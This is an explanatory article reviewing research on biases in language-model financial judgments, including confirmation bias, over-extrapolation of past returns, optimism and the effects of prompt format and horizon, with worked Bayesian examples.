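In the simplest form of Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number that reflects its strength. Suppose a model starts with a 70% probability that "buy" is right, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Each argument for buying doubles the odds and each argument against halves them. After two arguments for and three against:

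odds of "buy" = 2.33 × 2² / 2³ = 1.17

That is a probability of about 54%. The model should still buy, and if it always picks the likelier side, its flip rate is zero even though it has weighed every argument fairly.

A model with confirmation bias can end up in the same place. Suppose it starts at only 60%, or odds of 1.5, but lets each supporting argument multiply the odds by 2.5 instead of 2:

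odds of "buy" = 1.5 × 2.5² / 2³ = 1.17

Both models also give "buy" a probability of 70% when there are two arguments on each side, so their answers to these two prompts can't show which model is biased.

A fair reader would also become much less likely to flip once supporting arguments were added, so the sharp drop in flip rates doesn't prove bias either. In the fair model, the probability of "buy" falls to 23% with three arguments against buying and none for it, and rises back to 54% when two supporting arguments are added.

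### The same pattern in factual questions

Researchers had already seen this pattern outside finance. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models factual questions and recorded the answers the models gave from memory. They then showed each model passages supporting its answer, passages supporting a different one, or both.

Xie and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 9% of cases when given two opposing passages and no supporting ones, and in 50% when one supporting passage was added. ChatGPT's rate rose from 4% to 30%, so it still usually followed the majority. Lee and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models keep their beliefs even when most of the facts they are given contradict them, but Xie and colleagues also found that models generally chose the side with more evidence.

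Another of their comparisons is better evidence of confirmation bias. They increased the number of passages on each side from one to two. If a model only has a strong starting opinion, adding equally to both sides should not change how often it keeps its original answer. But seven of the eight models kept theirs more often, and ChatGPT's rate rose from 43% to 63%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed on a second set of questions, which needed several steps of reasoning. The researchers also drew on human-written text for the larger sets of passages, so the added passages may not have been equally convincing.

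*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) revisited the question with newer models and 450 facts, such as who directed a film. When GPT-5.5 was given a single sentence containing a false answer, it adopted that answer 98% of the time. If it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched 84% of the time. It switched 95% of the time on the most obscure third of the facts and 71% of the time on the best known. A justified prior would produce this difference, because a model's own answers are more reliable on well-known facts.

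The instructions mattered even more. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, they all followed the false sentence every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge, they followed it at rates from 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3). The stock prompt's instruction to "refer to the evidence below" is closer to the first of these, which may help explain the flip rates near 1.0. If the prompt contains only reasons to sell, a model that follows this instruction has little basis for buying, whatever its own opinion. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models can also be too ready to accept outside views when shown analysts' ratings.

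### How to tell a prior from a bias

Testers could first ask for a probability without presenting any arguments. In the example above, the fair model would give 70% and the biased one 60%. Testers could then add the same number of arguments to each side, as Xie and colleagues did. With four on each side, the fair model would stay at 70%, while the biased one would rise to 79%.

Park and colleagues took a step in this direction by varying the mix of buy and sell arguments from 0:4 to 4:0. They fitted a curve to each model's signed preference score:

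score = tanh(k(x − δ))

Here x is the balance of buy and sell arguments, δ is the balance at which the model buys and sells equally often, and k measures how strongly it responds to a change in the balance. The tanh function produces an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. It also has a convenient link to Bayes' rule, because the formula can be rewritten as:

log odds of "buy" = 2k(x − δ)

Each argument then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, just as in the example.

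Llama 4 Scout had a δ of −0.32, so it was evenly split between buying and selling only when it saw clearly more sell arguments than buy arguments. This preference for buying didn't come from a weak response to evidence, because Llama's k of 2.08 was slightly higher than the 1.90 of Mistral-24B, which had almost no overall lean. If x runs from −1 for all sell arguments to +1 for all buy arguments, each argument changed the odds by a factor of about 2.8 for Llama and 2.6 for Mistral, a little more than the doubling in the example.

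This still doesn't separate a prior from confirmation bias. Every prompt had four arguments in total, so giving extra weight to buy arguments would shift δ the same way as starting with a preference for buying. The curves also combine all the stocks, which could hide stubborn preferences for buying some and selling others.

*Martingale Score*, by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), uses a more general test. If a person updates their beliefs rationally, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change from their current belief alone. If the change were predictable, they should already have made it. The score, M, is the slope in this equation:

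change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

A positive M means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher rises 1 point more.

When six models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. With no special instructions, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.035 per step on forecasting questions and 0.142 on contested opinions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.034 and 0.116. These scores suggest entrenchment in two of the model families that Lee and colleagues tested. But He and colleagues studied how beliefs changed during a model's own reasoning, not in response to new outside evidence, and they used another model to judge how strongly each belief was expressed.

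The same test doesn't directly apply to the flip-rate experiment, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose arguments against each model's preference, so even a perfect reasoner's belief would move predictably. A fair version would record a model's probability for each stock, show it real news from after its training cutoff as the news arrived, and check whether its first estimate predicted the later changes.

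A model that weighs every argument correctly can still give bad advice if its prior is far too confident. To check the prior, testers would have to compare the model's initial probabilities with what the shares later did. Llama's 98 to 2 split on energy stocks is very hard to justify if it reflects a real belief about their prices.

These measurements don't cover how a model looks for evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a sequence of three numbers and asked them to find the hidden rule behind it by proposing other sequences. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess rather than ones that might prove it wrong. Each model in the stock experiment received all the arguments, but a model that does its own research could miss the opposing ones.

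### Models that reason before answering

Lee and colleagues warn that a reasoning model could simply compare the percentages. On these unbalanced prompts, that comparison gives a clear answer, so a model that always made it correctly would reverse its call every time in both tests, even when the opposing case was only slightly stronger.

The one reasoning model in Park and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1-14B, didn't behave that way. Its k of 1.56 was the lowest of the five. If x again runs from −1 to +1, its curve implies that it still bought about 19% of the time when given one argument for buying and three against. It is a small model, though, and larger ones may tally the arguments more reliably.

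Evidence from outside finance is mixed. He et al. found less entrenchment in DeepSeek R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, with scores of 0.021 against 0.034 on forecasting and 0.050 against 0.116 on contested opinions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from four families on 30 management decisions designed to reveal six biases. The reasoning versions were not reliably less biased, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce their bias. On the five decisions that tested for confirmation bias, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people on average, although Kraishan notes that five items are too few for that result to be reliable.

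## What do models predict when they see only past returns?

Models that see only a list of past returns mostly predict that recent winners will keep winning. This is the momentum view, the opposite of the contrarian lean that Lee and colleagues found with balanced arguments. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, the paper behind the talk that Markus' Academy summarised. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same ranking task that people had done on the Forcerank website, and compared both sets of rankings with the shares' later returns.

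### Ranking ten anonymous stocks

The test covers 1,283 weekly contests from February 2016 to December 2017. For each contest, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a table of ten stocks and their returns in each of the past 12 weeks, and asked it to predict how the stocks would rank by return in the following week. They left company names and dates out of the table to guard against look-ahead bias.

Unlike GPT-4o, the people knew which companies they were ranking and could read the news. Even so, their average rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with GPT-4o's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

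To find out how much each past week mattered, Chen and colleagues fitted this equation:

rank = c + β₁ × (return last week) + β₂ × (return two weeks ago) + … + β₁₂ × (return twelve weeks ago)

Rank runs from 1 (worst expected return) to 10 (best), and returns are in decimals, so 10% is 0.10. Each β measures how much a higher return in the corresponding week raises a stock's rank, holding its other returns fixed, so a positive β indicates a momentum forecast.

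GPT-4o's β₁ was 38.84. If two stocks have identical histories except that one returned 10 percentage points more last week, the equation ranks that stock about 3.9 places higher. The people's β₁ was 12.62, which gives a difference of about 1.3 places.

The table shows the effect of a 10-point difference in each of the past seven weeks. For the last column, Chen and colleagues replaced the rank with the stock's actual return in the following week. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

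| Week with the higher return | People's ranking (places) | GPT-4o's ranking (places) | Actual return next week (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | +1.26* | +3.88* | +0.12 |
| Two weeks ago | +0.23* | +0.29* | −0.31* |
| Three weeks ago | +0.22* | +0.19* | −0.39* |
| Four weeks ago | +0.26* | +0.09 | −0.28 |
| Five weeks ago | +0.23* | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Six weeks ago | +0.23* | +0.21* | +0.31* |
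| Seven weeks ago | +0.15* | −0.04 | +0.53* |

GPT-4o gave last week's return about 13 times as much weight as the return from the week before. Chen and colleagues put the ratio for people at about three, but their coefficients imply about 5.5. Either way, people weighted past returns more evenly than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o's forecasts ranked stocks almost entirely by last week's return. When Chen and colleagues used past ranks in their equation instead of past returns, the equation explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings, compared with 10% for people.

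### How wrong were the rankings?

Actual returns partly reversed, as they usually do over short periods. Stocks that had done well two or three weeks earlier did worse than others in the following week. GPT-4o's main mistake was to rely heavily on last week's return, which had no clear relation to the next week's return in this sample.

Stocks that GPT-4o ranked higher went on to earn slightly less, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues then isolated the part of each ranking that came from past returns and controlled for company size, valuation and other known influences on returns. Each place higher in the ranking then went with a return about 0.05 percentage points lower over the week, which was just short of significant. The result was clearer when GPT-4o received 24 weeks of returns instead of 12. The contests cover less than two years, so this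 is only modest evidence that following GPT-4o's rankings would have lost money, but there is no sign that it would have helped.

A ranking also can't show how strong an expectation is. An investor who expects last week's best stock to beat the worst by a hundredth of a percentage point would submit the same list as one who expects a 10-point gap. A forecaster who considers past returns useless still has to put the stocks in some order, and last week's order is a convenient choice. Requiring a ranking can therefore make a slight preference look firm, as can banning "hold" in balanced prompts.

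### Forecasts in percentages

Asking for a number avoids this problem. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to forecast next month's return for S&P 500 companies. Each prompt contained the company's previous 12 monthly returns, without its name or the dates. They collected 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

When last month's return was 10 points higher, Qwen's forecast was 3.9 points higher, so b was 0.39 in the simple extrapolation equation (forecast = a + b × last return). In the actual returns, b was about −0.05, meaning that a return 10 points higher was followed on average by a return half a point lower the next month, although this reversal was just short of statistically significant. Qwen gave much less weight to earlier months, with a b of 0.11 for the month before last and 0.04 or less for most months before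 that.

This is stronger evidence of over-extrapolation than the GPT-4o rankings, because forecasts and outcomes are in the same units. It also covers a longer period and a one-month horizon. Each extra point in Qwen's forecast went with an actual return 0.07 points lower.

### Gains, losses and different prompts

Chen and colleagues estimated separate weights for each week's gains and losses in how people and GPT-4o ranked stocks. For people, a loss last week lowered a stock's rank almost twice as much as an equal gain raised it (weights of 16.7 and 9.5). People also ranked stocks lower for losses from up to 12 weeks earlier, but older gains did not raise a stock's rank. GPT-4o gave slightly more weight to last week's gains (41.1) than to last week's losses (36.1). With older returns, it was more like people, often giving losses more weight than gains.

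Chen and colleagues then varied the information in the prompt. The table shows the weights GPT-4o gave to the two most recent weeks in each version.

| What GPT-4o received | Last week | Two weeks ago |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks of returns | 38.8 | 2.9 |
| 24 weeks of returns | 33.7 | 9.7 |
| 12 weeks of returns plus company data | 36.7 | 6.5 |
| The same numbers labelled as cash flow changes | 39.5 | 3.9 |
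| 12-week price charts | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| New contests, March to December 2023 | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| New contests, April to November 2024 | 25.6 | 3.5 |

The weight on last week's return was positive in every version, but its size varied considerably. With 24 weeks of returns, GPT-4o gave last week only 3.5 times as much weight as the week before, so the 13-to-1 ratio is partly a result of the shorter table. GPT-4o relied on last week's return almost as much when it also had company data, including trading volume, the highest price of the past year, profit margins and debt.

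In the cash flow version, Chen and colleagues left the numbers unchanged but described them as quarterly changes in companies' operating cash flow. GPT-4o extrapolated about as much as before. This suggests that it was continuing a series of numbers in a general way rather than applying a specific view about share prices. A person who believes in momentum in share prices might have no reason to expect the same pattern in company accounts.

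In the chart version, GPT-4o received ten images of daily prices, each starting at $100. It still favoured recent winners and gave gradually less weight to older returns. But past weekly returns explained only about 2% of the variation in its rankings, compared with 35% with the numerical table. The correlation with people's rankings also fell, from 0.28 to 0.05. Weekly returns are hard to read from a daily chart, so much of the variation may come from GPT-4o misreading the images.

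The last two rows of the table show a test for look-ahead bias. Chen and colleagues created new contests from randomly chosen stocks in 11 sectors, before and after the end of 2023, which they treat as GPT-4o's training cutoff. If the model extrapolated because it remembered how the shares had performed, the extrapolation should have been weaker after the cutoff, when the outcomes were not in its training data. Instead, the weight on last week's return was slightly higher after the cutoff (25.6) than before it (23.3).

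### Forecasts for the whole market

Models also extrapolate when forecasting the market as a whole. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the previous 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked whether the stock market would rise, stay the same or fall over the next six months. They repeated this for 438 months between 1987 and 2024, scoring each answer as 1, 0 or −1. They compared these scores with a survey that asks members of the American Association of Individual Investors the same question. The survey score is the share who expect a rise minus the share who expect a fall.

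When the market had done 5 points better in the previous month, GPT-4o's score was 0.46 higher on average, while the survey score was only 0.07 higher. The two numbers aren't perfectly comparable, because a survey averages the answers of people who disagree, while a model gives a single answer each time. Still, both scores rose with recent returns, without good reason, because none of the past 12 monthly returns was significantly related to the market's return over the next six months.

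Chen and colleagues got similar answers when they repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Model | Weight on last month | Weight on the month before | Correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.4 | – |
| o1-preview | 8.9 | 7.7 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 5.7 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 6.3 | 0.67 |

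Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest of the four models, gave the most weight to last month's return. Both it and o1-preview reason before answering, but reasoning did not remove the tendency in either model.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts and used a further prompt to summarise the answers. The main reason it gave was that recent returns had been positive, which suggested "upward momentum". This explanation agrees with the measured weights. Changing the instructions reduced the extrapolation but did not eliminate it.

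### Series with a known best forecast

Nobody knows the true relation between one month's stock return and the next, so researchers have also used simulated series in which they set that relation themselves. The usual formula is:

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random shock

Here ρ is the persistence, or how much of the current value carries over to the next one. Suppose μ is zero and the latest value is 20. The best forecast is then 16 if the persistence is 0.8, and 4 if it is 0.2. If the persistence is zero, every value is an independent random draw, so the best forecast is 0 whatever the latest value was.

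Suppose a forecaster always predicts half of the latest value, which is 10 in this example. When persistence is zero, any positive weight on the latest value is over-extrapolation, so this forecast is too high. It is also too high when persistence is 0.2, but too low when persistence is 0.8. A forecaster who uses the same weight for every series therefore over-extrapolates most when persistence is low.

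GPT-4o behaved much like this forecaster. Chen and colleagues simulated 12 months of market returns at seven levels of persistence, from −0.9 to 0.9, and asked GPT-4o the same question about the next six months. Its weight on the last month was 5.9 at a persistence of −0.9, 6.4 at zero and 6.6 at 0.9.

These weights relate to a score between −1 and 1, so they can't be compared with ρ directly. But the best forecast of the total return over six months puts this weight on the last month:

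ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶

The correct weight is about 4.2 when ρ is 0.9, zero when ρ is zero, and −0.2 when ρ is −0.9, but GPT-4o's weight hardly changed. Twelve numbers are too few to estimate persistence precisely, which explains part of the error. But at −0.9, good and bad months tend to alternate, and a careful reader would probably notice.

### Some larger models came close to the right weight

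Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that over-extrapolation depends on the model and on how far ahead it forecasts. They adapted an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had designed for people, simulating 100 series at each of six levels of persistence (ρ) from 0 to 1. Each model received a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two. The researchers then revealed the next value and asked again, for five rounds in total. They used the forecasts to calculate each model's perceived persistence, the ρ that would justify the weight it put on the latest value.

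GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than they were. The error was larger when true persistence was low, as in people's forecasts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bini and colleagues classify as the larger models in each family, gave past values close to the right weight when forecasting one step ahead.

So a model can read a series of past values without over-extrapolating. But these results don't show that size alone makes the difference, because each comparison involves only two models, and the companies that made them haven't published full details of how the models differ. An advanced model can still extrapolate strongly when the numbers are market returns, as the later results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show.

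The three larger models did overstate persistence when forecasting five steps ahead, but the measure may make the error sound worse than it was. The influence of the latest value fades with each step, so in a series with persistence ρ, its correct weight after five steps is ρ⁵. Bini and colleagues in effect take the fifth root of a forecast's weight to get the perceived persistence. In a series with no persistence, a weight of only 0.03 would count as a perceived persistence of about 0.5. If the latest value was 20, that forecast would be off by 0.6.

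The models' forecasts got worse when Bini and colleagues told them that the series followed a formula of the kind shown above, with a fixed persistence between 0 and 1. The larger models then over-extrapolated even when forecasting one step ahead. The same information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

### Erratic forecasts can look like extrapolation

Gao and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on Qwen3-32B, using numbers instead of charts. When the persistence was zero, the best forecast was always 0, but Qwen's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as the series' standard deviation of 20. Qwen was therefore treating random variation as informative.

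To measure this at each level of persistence, Gao and colleagues checked what happened after Qwen revised a forecast:

outcome − forecast = a + b × revision

The revision is Qwen's latest forecast of a value minus its forecast of the same value one round earlier. A negative b means that outcomes tend to fall below the forecast after Qwen raises it, a sign of overreaction. At zero persistence, b was −0.46, so raising a forecast by 10 was followed by an outcome 4.6 below it on average. At a persistence of 1, b was −0.26. People had also overreacted most in the least persistent series.

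However, this measure can't distinguish extrapolation from erratic forecasting. If Qwen's forecasts at zero persistence had been unrelated random numbers with the same spread, b would have been −0.44, almost exactly what Gao and colleagues found. Random errors also have less effect on b in persistent series, because more of each revision reflects real information. Erratic forecasts could therefore produce the whole pattern even if Qwen didn't lean towards the latest value.

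The wording may also have encouraged errors. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen to predict the change from the latest value, not the next value itself. If a series has no persistence and the latest value is 20, the best answer is a change of −20, which looks bold. Answering "no change" looks cautious, but it puts full weight on the latest value.

The stock forecasts don't have this weakness, because Gao and colleagues measured the weight on each past return directly. They later removed the overreaction by training Qwen on the best possible forecasts.

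### Optimism and narrow ranges

A forecaster can also be too optimistic, whatever weight it gives to recent returns. To test for this, Chen and colleagues picked 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and, for each month, ten stocks of different sizes. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of each stock's monthly returns and asked for the stock's expected return the following month. They also asked for a low figure that the actual return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

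GPT-4o's average forecast was 2.00% a month. The average return was 1.38% in the histories and 1.12% in the following month. Compounded for a year, the forecast amounts to a gain of about 27%, compared with 18% for the historical average.

The gap between the forecasts and the histories is well established, but the gap between the forecasts and the actual returns could be due to chance in this sample of about 500, because a single month's returns vary so much. An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), used 10,000 stock-months and found a similar gap that was statistically significant, with forecasts averaging 2.2% and actual returns averaging 1.15%.

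GPT-4o almost never forecast a negative return. This is not unreasonable, since investors rarely hold a stock they expect to lose money on. But it was also too optimistic about stocks with good histories, and more so in longer-term forecasts. Its mean forecast of the average monthly return over the next ten years was 4.11%. An investment that earned this every month would grow to about 126 times its original value in ten years.

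A model can extrapolate from past returns without being too optimistic on average. Qwen3-32B extrapolated strongly in Gao and colleagues' test, but its average forecast was 1.1% a month, the same as the average actual return. It was too positive about recent winners and too negative about recent losers, and the errors cancelled out.

GPT-4o's low and high figures form an 80% interval, which should contain the actual return 80% of the time, but its intervals contained the return 69% of the time. Intervals from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of each stock's past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

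Most of the shortfall came from large gains. On average, GPT-4o's interval ran from −10.8% to +10.3%, while the historical percentiles ran from −10.7% to +14.1%. Its low figure was about right, but its high figure was too low, so 19% of actual returns were above it, nearly twice as many as there should have been. Yet its forecasts of the average return were too high.

The size of this error is uncertain. In the larger 2024 sample, GPT-4o's intervals contained 76.9% of returns, compared with 79.0% for the historical percentiles. The historical percentiles did about equally well in both samples, so an unusual set of stocks doesn't explain why GPT-4o did worse in the later one.

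Even the worse result is much better than company finance chiefs achieved. When Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked them to forecast the return on the US stock market, their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because its prompt included years of past returns. Hartzmark and Sussman found that people also do better when they receive historical data, although they remain biased. They also found that people become less optimistic when asked to assign probabilities to a set of possible return ranges. Asking GPT-4o to do this did not make it less optimistic.

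### Price charts and return charts

The format of a chart affects people and GPT-4o in opposite directions. A price chart shows the level of a share price as a line, while a return chart shows the gain or loss in each period as a bar. Both can contain the same information. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber found that people are more optimistic after seeing a price chart, and that they expect higher returns when asked for a percentage return than when asked for a future price.

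Chen and colleagues tested both effects on GPT-4o with 12-month charts for the same 500 stock-months. Its forecasts for the next month were 1.76 percentage points higher with return charts than with price charts. Asking for a price rather than a return made little difference.

This effect is large enough to reverse the finding on optimism. GPT-4o's forecasts were above the historical average when it was given a return chart and below it when it was given a price chart. Its stock forecasts are therefore optimistic only for some ways of presenting the data. An investor who uploads a screenshot of a price chart may get a more pessimistic forecast than one who pastes in the monthly returns.

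Charts can also influence how much a model chooses to invest. Bini and colleagues showed six models price charts for 1,000 US stocks and asked how much of a sum of 1,000 they would invest in each for the next 12 months. The researchers estimated which daily returns attract the most visual attention, using a method that an earlier study had developed for people. The larger models invested more when these returns were high, as people do, while the smaller models relied on them less. The larger models had also made nearly unbiased one-step forecasts. Bini and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for certain kinds of stocks, not as a mistaken forecast.

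### Evidence on newer models

Researchers have measured extrapolation from real stock or market returns in GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, most of which are old by the standards of late 2026. Of these, only GPT-4o was given the Forcerank test.

Models have remained too optimistic over several generations. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) tested the more recent models GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai). All three predicted a gain in 69 to 70% of cases, although only 51% of the stocks rose.

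The three models also predicted much smaller price moves than occurred, typically about 0.4 times the actual size. This is harder to call a bias, because a good forecast of the average outcome should be smaller than most actual moves.

In the last of the three test periods, a simple momentum rule beat all three models on a selected set of tasks. It scored 42.5, compared with 38.6 for GPT-5.6, 36.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 28.1 for GLM-5.3. A model that extrapolated the trend might therefore have looked skilful in that period.

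## Why do models look contrarian in one test and trend-following in another?

Lee and colleagues gave six models a momentum argument and a contrarian argument about the same stock, and five of them mostly sided with the contrarian one. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, models given only past returns mostly expected recent winners to keep winning.

Both results can be true because the tests differ in at least five ways. None of these teams changed one difference at a time, so any ranking of the explanations is an inference from separate experiments. The evidence best supports the difference between written arguments and bare numbers, perhaps combined with the difference between choosing and forecasting. There is less support for the horizon or the choice of models than for any other explanation.

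| | Argument test | Stock rankings | Stock forecasts | Market forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two short written arguments | 12 weekly returns for each of ten stocks | 12 monthly returns | 12 monthly returns |
| Company | Named | Unnamed | Unnamed | The stock market as a whole |
| Horizon | None stated | One week | One month | Six months |
| Answer | Buy or sell | Ranking from 1 to 10 | Percentage return | Up, no change or down |
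| Models | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and four others | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Usual lean | Contrarian | Momentum | Momentum | Momentum |

### Written arguments or bare numbers

When a model reads arguments, it may draw on investment advice in its training text, including warnings against chasing a rising price, but when it reads a column of returns, it may simply continue the pattern.

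GPT-4o's answers to Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. It extrapolated just as strongly when they relabelled the returns as cash flows. When they asked which mistakes investors make with past returns, it listed extrapolation first, and it could also summarise the research on short-term reversals. But it still extrapolated when they gave it the returns themselves.

One of their prompts falls between the two kinds of test. It gave GPT-4o the monthly market returns and a note that investors often expect trends to continue, but that these expectations usually predict poorly. The note included an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. The weight on last month's return fell by about a third, from 9.2 to 6.2, but stayed positive. Every prompt in the argument test includes a reason to expect a reversal, while the ordinary return prompts include none. This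 difference could explain much of the gap between the results, although nobody has tested this directly.

One weakness of this explanation is that financial writing is not mainly contrarian. Gao and colleagues argue that journalism, analyst reports and investor forums are full of language that projects trends forward, and that models extrapolate because they learned from it. Arguments could make a model contrarian only if they called up a narrower kind of text, such as advice to buy shares that have fallen too far.

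Second, GPT-4o was more optimistic after a good month even in simulated returns where good and bad months tended to alternate, so it doesn't really continue the pattern in the data.

Researchers could test this explanation by presenting the same price history as a table of returns, a plain description ("the share fell 4% last week after rising 2% the week before"), and a pair of arguments about what happens next. If putting the data into words is enough to change a model's predictions, the plain description should weaken its tendency to follow momentum. If a model predicts a reversal only when given a reason for one, only the arguments should weaken that tendency.

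### Familiar companies or anonymous series

Lee and colleagues chose well-known companies so that the models would know something about them. Names can affect a model's advice. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested seven models and found that they consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares.

Favouring a company can't produce a contrarian lead by itself, because the design of the argument test cancels out a general tendency to buy. The company's name would have to change how the model interprets a price move. For example, a model with a rough idea of what Apple is worth might see a fall as a discount and a rise as overpricing, but it would have no such idea of an unnamed stock's value.

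This is a conjecture, and some evidence counts against it. GPT-4o relied on last week's return almost as much when Chen and colleagues added company accounts and valuation ratios, which gave some indication of whether each stock was cheap. People in the Forcerank contests knew the company names and still favoured recent winners, although names may affect people and models differently.

A direct test would show models the same return histories with real names, invented names and no names. It would need data from after the models' training cutoff to avoid look-ahead bias. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models can recall exact economic and financial figures from before their cutoff, and can identify hidden companies and dates from very little context. Telling the models to ignore later information did not prevent this. They found no such recall for dates after the cutoff.

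### A short, long or missing horizon

The argument prompt doesn't specify a time horizon. Prices have tended to reverse over short horizons, so a model that assumed a short one would have some reason to take the contrarian side.

But the horizon can't explain the momentum results, although it might explain part of the contrarian lead. If models adjusted their view to the horizon in this way, they should have given contrarian answers in the one-week ranking test, but GPT-4o strongly favoured the previous week's winners. Models also leaned towards momentum when they forecast one month and six months ahead.

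This explanation would be the easiest to test. Researchers could add "over the next week" or "over the next twelve months" to the argument prompt. If the contrarian lead shrank or reversed at twelve months, the models would be responding to the horizon roughly in line with historical returns. If the lead stayed the same, the missing horizon would not matter.

### Choosing or forecasting

A model's choices can depart from its own forecasts. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed this by adapting an experiment that Kuhnen and Knutson designed for people. Each model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of a gain, and a bad stock had a 25% chance. The model wasn't told which kind of stock it had. It made six choices about the same stock and saw the stock's result after each one.

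Before every choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and asked what past events or memories it brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The 691 pictures included happy scenes, such as a successful marriage proposal, and unhappy ones, such as a sports team's defeat. Ten volunteers rated how positive each picture was. After seeing the stock's result, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good. Eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 each completed 100 rounds of six choices.

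Bayes' rule gives the correct probability after n results, of which k were gains:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

After two gains and one loss, the probability that the stock is good is 75%. If p is that probability, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which beats the $3 bond only when p is above 80%. At 75%, the stock's expected payoff is $2.50, so a model that maximizes expected payoff should choose the bond.

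Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. Each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points, or about 15 points from the lowest group to the highest. Zheng reports 16.8 points because he counts ten steps, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart. The pictures had almost no effect on the stated probabilities, which averaged 49%, compared with a correct average of 50%.

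Part of this contrast may come from the order of the questions. The models chose right after describing the picture, but estimated the probability only after seeing the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the picture slightly affected the estimates too, although it still affected choices much more.

The models' choices also departed from their stated probabilities when Zheng removed the pictures, and when the instructions told them to use only their stated probability. In the main experiment, the models chose the stock more often than their probabilities justified. A taste for risk could explain that, but not why a cheerful picture led to more risk-taking.

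Zheng argues that a picture leads a model to recall related content, which then affects its choice. For example, a picture of a joyful man with a pile of money led one model to recall Apple's strong past share performance, and it chose the stock. With the same picture, models chose the stock more often when the memories they described were more positive.

Further training had a similar effect. GPT-4o mini chose the stock 59% of the time after training on invented good financial news and 34% of the time after training on bad news. The rates were 51% after positive restaurant reviews and 42% after negative ones. The pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models less than the older ones.

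If choices depend on what a prompt brings to mind, a word like "oversold" might lead a model to buy a stock without changing its price forecast. The same model could then make contrarian choices and trend-following forecasts. This explanation goes beyond Zheng's evidence because the experiment did not include price trends.

Asking for a choice also doesn't necessarily make a model contrarian. Zheng's models were more likely to choose the stock if it had just gained $10, even after controlling for the probability they had stated. Chen and colleagues' market question allowed only three answers, much like a buy, hold or sell call, yet the models' answers still followed momentum. Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model the same evidence in separate conversations, asking for a forecast in one and a buy or sell call in the other.

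### Different models and generations

The argument test and the return tests had no models in common, but some of their models were closely related. Qwen3-235B had the largest contrarian lead in the argument test, while Qwen3-32B extrapolated strongly from monthly returns. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no lean in the argument test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro put more weight on last month's market return than the other three models in its return test. Differences between companies or model generations are therefore unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results. Running both tests on the same models would settle this question.

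Bini and colleagues found that as models become larger or more advanced, their preferences become more like people's, while their beliefs become more rational. This is another reason why tests of choices might give different results from tests of forecasts.

Bini and colleagues gave twelve models 16 questions from psychology research, alongside their forecasting and price-chart experiments. The models came from four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), with a large model, a smaller one from the same generation and an older one from each. Every model answered every question 100 times.

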